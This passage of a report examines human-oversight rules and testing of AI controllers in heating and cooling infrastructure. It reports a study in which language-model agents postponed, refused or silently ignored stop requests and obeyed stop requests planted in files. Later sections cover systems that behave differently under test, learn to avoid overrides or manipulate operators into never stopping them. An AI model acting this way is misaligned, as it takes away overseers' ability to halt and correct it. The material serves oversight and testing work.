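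### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 ask for

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI. The instructions must include the system's tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. For a cooling optimiser, the instructions might include a warning that its training data contained no days above 38 °C.

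*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, requires a design that people can oversee effectively, with suitable interface tools. Whoever has this job must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
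- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities belong to the people the deployer assigns to oversight. Someone living in a flat that the system heats gets none of them.

*Article 15* requires the system to be suitably accurate and as resilient as possible to faults, including faults in its surroundings. Providers may achieve this resilience with backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" allows other methods, but most plants probably could not reach a safe state without some kind of fallback controller.

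Article 15 also requires designers of systems that keep learning after installation to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data used for later decisions. For example, an optimiser that never runs the water above 8 °C gathers no evidence about whether 9 °C would be fine.

### A heating network and an office

A district heating network pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings. An optimiser can reduce the heat lost from the pipes by lowering the water temperature. If it lowers the temperature too much, the most distant flats get cold, and *Legionella* bacteria may grow in hot water tanks that are no longer hot enough.

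If the optimiser is intended only to save energy, it is probably outside the high-risk category, even when a critical entity uses it. It would probably fall inside if its provider also intended it to detect dangerous pressure and stop the pumps. The second half of the legal definition leaves some doubt about the energy-only optimiser, because its failure could endanger people whatever its purpose. On the other hand, *Recital 55*, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that infrastructure can function without, and that description fits poorly with software that sets the temperature of the whole network. The final guidelines could settle the question, but the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred to them as a draft in September 2026.

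Article 14 does not apply to the office system, because the system saves energy in one building, has no protective function and does not supply heating to the public.

The heating company would be wise to meet Article 14 anyway. The "stop" control should disconnect the optimiser but leave the pumps running, with a simple rule setting the water temperature. For example, the rule could set the water to 70 °C when it is 0 °C outside and add one degree for every degree below that, reaching 85 °C at −15 °C. The rule would have to run on equipment that works without the optimiser, for the reasons seen in the Tokyo failure.

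Even a perfect stop takes time to affect customers. Suppose the water travels at one metre per second, so it takes about 83 minutes to reach the furthest building, 5 km away. If the optimiser makes the water too cool for an hour before an operator stops it, the cool water reaches that building 23 minutes after the stop and keeps arriving for an hour. An operator who looked only at the building's temperature would see it fall after the stop and might conclude that the override had made things worse. The display should therefore show where the cool water is and when it will have passed.

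To oversee this system, an operator would also need to compare its choices with something familiar. If the screen showed the optimiser's 64 °C next to the 75 °C that the simple rule would choose, the operator could ask why they differed without understanding the model.

In the office, the equivalent of a stop button could be a labelled switch in the plant room that returns the building to its ordinary schedule, with ventilation and frost protection still on. Because the building may be empty at night, the system should also return to that schedule by itself if a room leaves an agreed temperature range, and notify the building manager in the morning.

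### US guidance on operational technology

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for infrastructure in general. The closest document is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, cited earlier for its advice on logs and false positives. It advises infrastructure owners and operators but creates no legal duties.

In their guidance, CISA and its partners warn of two dangers that a stop button alone would not remove. One is drift, in which a model of the process becomes less accurate over time, and the other is that AI may bypass a plant's safety processes. They want clear procedures that keep a person "in the loop", meaning that somebody takes part in the decision. They also encourage operators to strengthen safeguards and keep monitoring the AI's performance after installation.

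Continuous monitoring deals with drift better than a single approval. Suppose a model predicts water temperature with an average error of 0.3 °C when engineers approve the model, and the error grows by 0.05 °C a month as pumps wear. A safety margin of 0.5 °C would be too small after about four months, but an annual review would not detect the problem until the error had reached 0.9 °C.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 for organisations of every kind, is voluntary too. Power grids are an exception, because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. A grid company must meet these standards whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI system makes the decisions, so it is answerable for the result. That obligation alone does not specify how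 an AI controller should hand over control.

### Overseers without time or information

Critics of human oversight rules object that a person can be formally in charge without any real chance to intervene. For example, an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that people are not always good at evaluating AI decisions, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

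For infrastructure, time is at least as big a problem. If an operator needs two minutes to check each decision of a controller that acts every five minutes, the checks take 9.6 hours a day. Checking three controllers would take almost 29 hours, so one person could not keep up even on duty around the clock. The operator could still press "stop", but would have to decide when with very little idea of what the controllers were doing.

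*EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) makes deployers responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Requiring more than authority is useful, since Enbridge's operators had the power to stop the pipeline but deferred to a specialist. Providers also can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person. The European Commission writes in its draft that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, which determines its classification. Yet the draft excludes one grid anomaly detector partly because a human operator checks its findings, which comes close to letting human involvement decide the classification.

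The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weaker because awareness does not give anyone more time. The Metrorail controllers would have had too little time however alert they were.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* devoted to Article 14, based on the 2024 version of the Act. Harmonised standards should eventually help too. But inspectors would still need a way to tell real oversight from nominal oversight, which is the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but finding out whether they would press it in time takes a far more expensive exercise with real operators.

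A more demanding approach would place the burden on the organisation instead of the operator. Before using the AI, the heating company would have to show in an exercise that its night shift can detect a bad temperature decision and correct it before flats get cold. If the shift could not, the company would need tighter automatic limits or more staff. This seems better for controllers that act too often for anyone to review, because it treats a failed exercise as a design fault instead of blaming the person on duty.

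### Numbers the rules do not give

Neither the Act nor CISA's guidance sets a maximum number of warnings per operator, although industrial guidance on alarm rates has existed for years. Neither specifies how quickly an override must take effect. Regulators can set a deadline, as the US pipeline rule adopted after Marshall does by giving companies 30 minutes to act on signs of a rupture.

The articles also leave open how a system should signal doubt. Article 13 requires a provider to declare the system's general accuracy, but a controller could meet that requirement without ever signalling uncertainty about a particular decision. Article 14 does not specify whether uncertainty should appear as a number, a light or a handover, or how well calibrated it has to be.

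Some of this vagueness is justified, because Article 14 covers both software that grades students and software that protects a power grid, and no single time limit would suit both. Separate standards for each kind of infrastructure could set useful time limits.

Buyers do not have to wait for them. The European Commission notes that a critical entity can write the Act's requirements into its purchasing contracts without revealing its status, and that other organisations may choose to do the same. A heating company could go further and set its own figures, such as requiring the optimiser to release control within ten seconds of a stop command, give a reason for every handover, and send no more than two non-urgent warnings per shift. It could also require that when the optimiser reports 90% confidence of staying within its limits, it stays within them in at least 85% of cases over a winter.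 The right figures will differ between networks, and the company would have to check them on its own plant before approving the system.

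## Testing whether a controller warns, defers and stops

A contract can require an optimiser to release control within ten seconds, but someone still has to test whether it does. In October 2026 researchers published a large test of whether language models doing software tasks stop when asked. The models did not control pumps or chillers, but the findings show how much the result of a stop test depends on the way the request arrives.

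### Stop requests in recorded tasks

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point and inserted a request to stop. They then had a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it, and it could first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. They counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

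The six kinds of request were a plain "stop now", an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had almost used up its budget for text. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks in each of three settings. They made every kind of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where they work through a command line. It was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real developers. Some models did much worse than these averages. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests.

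Models sometimes failed to comply even after a signature check confirmed that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after this confirmation. In one bug-fixing test, Kimi K3 checked the request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was finished but "unsubmitted".

The researchers had also run the six requests without any signature or way to check the sender. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results and those from a test of the opposite error. In that test, the researchers planted 32 false stop requests per model in files and query results that the agent read while working.

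| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stops for planted requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the sender, agents can ignore fewer genuine stop requests only by obeying more planted ones. The table supports this in general, since Gemini stopped for almost everything and Qwen for much less. But all the planted requests used the overseer's emergency halt, while the non-compliance figures average over six kinds of request. Fable 5 ignored the budget warning 70% of the time, which accounts for half of its 23% non-compliance rate. It disobeyed only 4% of the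 genuine emergency halts and stopped for one of the 32 planted ones, so it could mostly tell them apart without a signature, at least with that wording.

The benefit of the signature check is also hard to isolate, because the check came with instructions about a trusted operator and a line in each request labelling it as signed. GPT-5.6-Sol used the check in only 7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, yet its non-compliance fell from 3.7% to 0.3%. The label alone may have been enough to cause this drop, and a forger could copy it. The main tests can't show whether the label was enough, because none of the benchmark checks returned a failed signature.

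Without the signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing or postponing. A test that counted only refusals would have missed these responses. A test of a plant controller therefore has to measure what the equipment does after a stop command, regardless of what the controller reports.

### Authenticating a stop command

On many industrial networks, equipment cannot check who sent a command. According to MeriTalk, CISA warned in February 2026 that attackers on such networks can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit". Secure versions of the common protocols have existed for over two decades, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators told CISA they were costly and hard to maintain. Some also feared that equipment would drop critical safety messages if a certificate,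 the digital document that ties a key to its owner, expired.

Forged stop commands have already disrupted infrastructure. In August 2023, false emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in Poland, and a simple walkie-talkie seemed to be enough to send them, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reports that the hackers transmitted the signal on railway frequencies. The radio system did not use AI. Letting anybody send a stop command protects passengers from real danger but also allows forged stops like these.

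The balance is different for a cooling optimiser. A forged handover costs the optimiser's savings, perhaps a tenth of the plant's energy use until somebody notices, provided that the fallback controller works. Refusing a genuine handover could cost the servers. Restoring AI control is less urgent, and an attacker might want to do it just after staff have switched a faulty optimiser off. A sensible test therefore sends every kind of request in both directions:

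| Request sent over the network | To hand over to the fallback | To restore AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Obey | Obey |
| Right key, expired certificate | Obey and report it | Refuse and report it |
| No signature, or a false one | Refuse and report it | Refuse and report it |
| Copy of an old signed request | Refuse and report it | Refuse and report it |

The last row is possible only if the signature covers the time of the request and the machine it is for. Biyani and colleagues did something similar by signing the task's identifier and the time of issue. A switch in a locked plant room needs no signature, because the lock already limits who can use it. The switch also lets staff stop the optimiser if the network rejects a genuine command by mistake.

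Messages can be signed without being encrypted, so technicians can still read them when looking for a fault. Help Net Security cites a 3-millisecond limit for certain protection messages on electrical networks, and older devices might miss that limit if they had to check signatures. But a handover between a cooling optimiser and its fallback can wait a second or two.

The check should also happen outside the AI. In the software tests, the model decided whether to check a request and whether to obey it, but in a plant the building management system can verify the command and disconnect the optimiser without involving it. The main question is then whether the handover works.

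### Tests in a simulator

A test programme should start where failures are harmless. A simulator can also repeat the same afternoon as often as the engineers like, which no real plant can do. They could work through these steps:

1. Run the controller without faults and record everything. Engineers who inject faults into vehicle controllers call this a "golden run", according to *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025).
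2. Repeat the run with the same weather and occupancy, but inject one sensor fault, such as a slow drift, a frozen reading, a sudden offset or missing data. Any difference from the golden run is then due to the fault.
3. Add unfamiliar conditions, such as a heatwave beyond the training data or a replacement chiller with different performance.
4. Command overrides at random moments, including during a chiller start and in the middle of a fault.
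5. Cut the connection between the optimiser and the plant, first completely and then in one direction only. Delay some messages too, so that the optimiser acts on old readings.
6. Return control to the optimiser and watch the plant for several hours.

Step 4 uses random timing because testing only at a few convenient moments can give a misleading result. In the software tests, non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 0.3% near the start of a task to 1.2% near the end, while on Terminal-Bench it was highest around the middle. In a plant, an override that works well during steady operation may fail when a pump has started but its valve has not yet opened.

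Step 6 can reveal faults that the override itself does not. A PID loop that keeps accumulating error while disconnected, a fault called integral windup, may overreact when reconnected. An optimiser might also resume its earlier plan even though the plant has since changed.

Simulators omit some real operating conditions. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) lists perfect weather forecasts among the simplifications in its experiments with BOPTEST, a standard simulator for building controllers. The experiments also reset the simulated building between training episodes, which put the controller at a completely new operating point. A handover test must not include this reset, because the optimiser has to handle whatever state the fallback leaves the building in.

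The test should also count wrong decisions and physical harm separately. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* did this for ventilation in 20 simulated zones, comparing a controller that used imperfect carbon dioxide sensors with one given the true levels. With ordinary sensor errors, the two disagreed on 2.6% of decisions, split about evenly between needless and missed ventilation. With eight times the drift, they disagreed on 7%, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

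An attempt to improve the controller by using the median of the last three readings, a common way to remove noise, made it worse. Disagreement rose from 2.6% to 6.3% with no real benefit, presumably because the median lags behind a changing level.

Sensor faults can do harm that the study's averages would miss. The study used a made-up building with a simple on/off rule, and it averaged the results over 30 days and many zones, so one room could have had bad air for a day without changing the averages much. O'Neill (2021) reports in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* that a fault-tolerant design significantly reduced temperature violations under several patterns of sensor fault, so in that case the faults did affect the rooms. A test report should include the worst room as well as the average.

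Engineers should also choose faults that defeat the controller's own checks. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a method that uses simultaneous readings from healthy sensors to predict what a suspect sensor should read. This works only if the building has redundant sensors, so the tests should include a fault in a sensor with no neighbours and a fault that shifts the readings of several neighbouring sensors by the same amount.

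### Real equipment, then the real plant

A simulated chiller carries out every command, but a real one may have a sticking valve or an unresponsive controller. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulation of everything else, and its two forms suit different questions.

*Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) describes the first form. Its testbed connects a real building management server and real local controllers to a simulated building, and records the network traffic between them. Engineers can use it to crash a controller or flood the network, as happened in Tokyo, and then try the override. For the second form, Chen, Lo and Payne (2023), in *Development of a Hardware-in-the-loop Testbed for Laboratory Performance Verification*, connected real heating and cooling equipment to a simulated building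 with simulated occupants. This setup shows how the equipment behaves under weather the engineers choose. It is better for measuring how long an override takes to have a physical effect.

Engineers should test on site last, starting on a mild day with one chiller and a technician at the manual controls. They also need to set in advance the temperature at which they will abandon the test. These tests should check what differs from the laboratory, such as the site's wiring, its old settings and the people on shift.

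The Trane trials alternated controllers daily, so each site had up to about 90 handovers. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover when they compared energy use, but those are the hours to study in a handover test. Any site that alternates controllers this way could collect months of handover data at almost no extra cost.

### Five measures and a cooling-plant example

Suppose engineers run 1,000 one-hour tests of a cooling optimiser in a simulator, most with a fault or unfamiliar weather. A test counts as a failure if the chilled water goes above its limit, which happens in 100 tests. Nobody responds to warnings during the tests, because a successful response would prevent the failure and make a correct warning look false.

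The engineers first need to decide which warnings count as useful. The grid competition accepted only alarms sent between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. For this plant, the minimum lead time should be based on how long a successful override takes, including the time to decide on it. If operators need 6 minutes to decide and the slowest successful override takes 9 minutes to affect the water, a useful warning has to arrive at least 15 minutes ahead.

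| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning coverage | Failures preceded by a useful warning ÷ all failures | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
| Warning precision | Useful warnings ÷ all warnings | 70 ÷ 175 = 40% |
| Calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and actual success, weighted by the number of predictions | 3.4 percentage points |
| Override time | Time from the command to a measured physical effect | At most 9 minutes in 49 of 50 trials; no effect in one |
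| Change after overrides | Difference in choices from an identical copy that nobody overrode | Cold water on 14 evenings instead of 30 |

Of the 105 warnings that were not useful, 12 came too late and 93 came in hours without a failure. The precision of 40% depends on how common failures are, and the engineers caused failures in one test hour in ten. If the real plant fails in one hour in 1,000, it will have about nine failures a year. At the warning rates seen in the test, the optimiser would give about six useful warnings and 900 needless ones a year, a precision below 1%. The real precision should be higher, because ordinary hours contain fewer confusing faults than test hours. Engineers could measure it by running the optimiser on ordinary days, without letting it control anything, and counting its warnings.

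The calibration error comes from comparing predictions in groups. At the start of each hour, the optimiser states how confident it is that the water will stay within its limit:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Stayed within the limit | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 99% | 0 |
| 90% | 300 | 246 | 82% | 8 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |

calibration error = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4 points

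This average is low mainly because the optimiser is well calibrated in the easy hours. An operator needs the confidence figure most in the other 400 hours, when it is 8 to 10 points too high. The test report should give the gap for each group as well as the average.

To measure override time, the engineers should start the clock when somebody presses the switch and stop it when a separate sensor detects a change in the water. Suppose the software confirms the handover in 4 seconds every time. In 49 of the 50 hardware trials the water responds within 9 minutes, but in one it never does because a valve controller has frozen. An average override time would have to leave out that trial, which is the most important of the 50, so the engineers should also report the share of overrides that work, in this case 98%.

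The last measure compares two identical copies of the controller, both still learning, in simulators with the same weather. Operators override one copy 20 times when it chooses unusually cold water, and never override the other. Over the next 50 winter evenings, the first copy chooses cold water 14 times and the second 30 times, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A safely interruptible learning rule should produce almost no difference. Engineers then need to find out whether the first copy has learned to avoid oversight or has learned a good reason to avoid cold water.

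### How little 300 faultless trials can prove

Suppose an override works in 300 trials out of 300. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate of about 1% is therefore still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence. In general, the highest compatible rate p after n faultless trials comes from

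(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

| Faultless trials | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 5.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A building could pass a monthly override drill for a year even if its override fails one time in five. Even at a failure rate of 1%, a company with 100 buildings that each need an override once a month would have about 12 failures a year.

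If a trial fails, the count has to start again after the repair. Suppose trial 212 reveals a frozen valve controller and engineers change its software. The first 211 trials tested the old version, so adding them to the new ones would overstate the evidence for the repair.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Fable 5 had no recorded non-compliance in about 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests with the signature check, which would put its failure rate below 0.1%. But those tests used only 50 different tasks. If the result depended entirely on the task, they would count as only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 6%. Biyani and colleagues note that recording no failures does not establish zero risk. In a plant, 300 trials on the same quiet morning are much weaker evidence than 300 spread over different seasons, loads and shifts.

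Even when trials are independent, their results apply only to the conditions tested. Fable 5's non-compliance was 23% in the runs without a signature check, and nobody could have predicted that figure from tests with the check, however many they ran.

### Measuring the operators too

The cooling-plant example assumed that operators take 6 minutes to decide, and this figure has to come from real people. Suppose operators choose the right response to 90% of useful warnings, and that the three parts fail independently. The share of failures that the plant avoids is then

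0.70 (useful warning) × 0.90 (right response) × 0.98 (working override) = 62%

Making the override perfect would increase this only to 63%, while improving warning coverage to 85% would increase it to 75%. Unless engineers also measure the operators, they might spend their budget on the wrong part.

In the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier, Amazu and colleagues measured participants' performance from the simulator's log, without attaching anything to them. In the two simpler failures, reaction time ran from the start of the fault until the participant switched a valve from automatic to manual. In the alarm flood, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when the researchers assumed a colleague on site would have repaired the cooling. A data centre could use a similar drill, with staff trying to keep the rooms safe until a technician arrives.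 Amazu and colleagues write that manual interventions are logged in real plants but rarely analysed.

A drill should also measure workload. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that operators who followed an AI agent's advice more closely tended to be more aware of the plant's state and perform better, but also to have a higher workload. An operator who does well in a 20-minute drill might not keep that up for a whole shift.

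In both studies the AI advised people who were already working on the problem. It is harder to take over from a controller that has run the plant alone for weeks, a situation that Amazu and colleagues describe as leaving operators "out of the loop". Working operators with experience of AI are also hard to find for such studies, because AI decision support in grid control rooms was still in its infancy in 2025, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. A company that wants to know how its own night shift would respond will have to run its own test.

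Such drills should be unannounced and fairly rare. If operators know when a fault will occur, the drill measures how they behave when they are waiting for one. Frequent drills also make warnings seem more reliable than they are, since every drill warning corresponds to a fault. Staff should agree in advance to unannounced drills, and a supervisor should be able to end one immediately if a real fault occurs.

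A plant that runs four drills a year with each of ten operators gets 40 results. If 36 are successful, the estimated success rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 76% and 97%. Forty results are enough to find a badly labelled switch or a warning nobody understands, but not to prove that the night shift is reliable.

### Combined faults, later updates and recognisable tests

Engineers can test single faults fairly thoroughly, but there are too many combinations to test the same way. A plant with 30 possible faults has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Running 300 one-hour trials of each pair on real hardware would take about 15 years. Simulators are much faster, and the ventilation study simulated more than 1,000 months of operation in under three minutes on one computer. But a simulator contains only the faults that somebody put into it, and nobody would have included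 the supplier's bug that disabled the cooling in Tokyo.

Engineers can start with the failures most likely to occur together. They can list everything that shares a power supply, network switch, PLC or supplier's software, then disable each shared part and try the override. This tests directly for common-cause failures and takes a few dozen hardware trials instead of thousands.

Updates can also make old test results irrelevant. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so a version that passed a test on Monday would have been replaced by Tuesday. During the trials, engineers made several changes to the software that carried out the AI's commands, and someone recalibrated the chillers' temperature sensors, which made their readings jump. A single approval would therefore have covered very little of what ran. None of these changes was careless, and the retraining may have helped,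 because the savings grew over time.

The amount of retesting should depend on the change. After each daily retraining, software can run the new version through a stored set of simulated faults overnight and keep the old version if the new one does worse. A change to the PLCs, the network or the handover software requires new hardware trials, because it could break the override. Engineers should also replace some of the stored faults regularly. If they keep selecting versions that pass the same 300 scenarios, they will get a controller that suits those scenarios and may be no better at others.

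Some systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each recording was to come from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the benchmark recordings averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The sessions with real developers averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a collection of recordings from ordinary use. Without the stop request, the developer sessions averaged 0.43, so the request itself made them look much more like tests to the judges. The scores do not measure whether the tested models noticed this or changed their behaviour because of it.

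A cooling optimiser without a language model can learn to act differently in a test, even though it has no concept of one. If it is trained in a simulator with perfect forecasts and noiseless sensors, it can come to rely on them. If overrides always come at 10 am on Tuesdays, a learning controller may prepare for that time and handle overrides badly at others. Engineers can reduce both problems by replaying recorded plant data with its noise and gaps, and by sending test overrides at random times through the same channel as real ones.

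ShutdownMod does not test whether an agent prevents its operator from sending a stop request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. Engineers could test a plant controller for this in a simulator by letting it change an alarm threshold, a sensor's calibration or the timing of its reports, and comparing it with a copy that cannot make these changes. If the controller that can make them receives fewer overrides although its simulated rooms are just as hot, it has learned to hide the problem.
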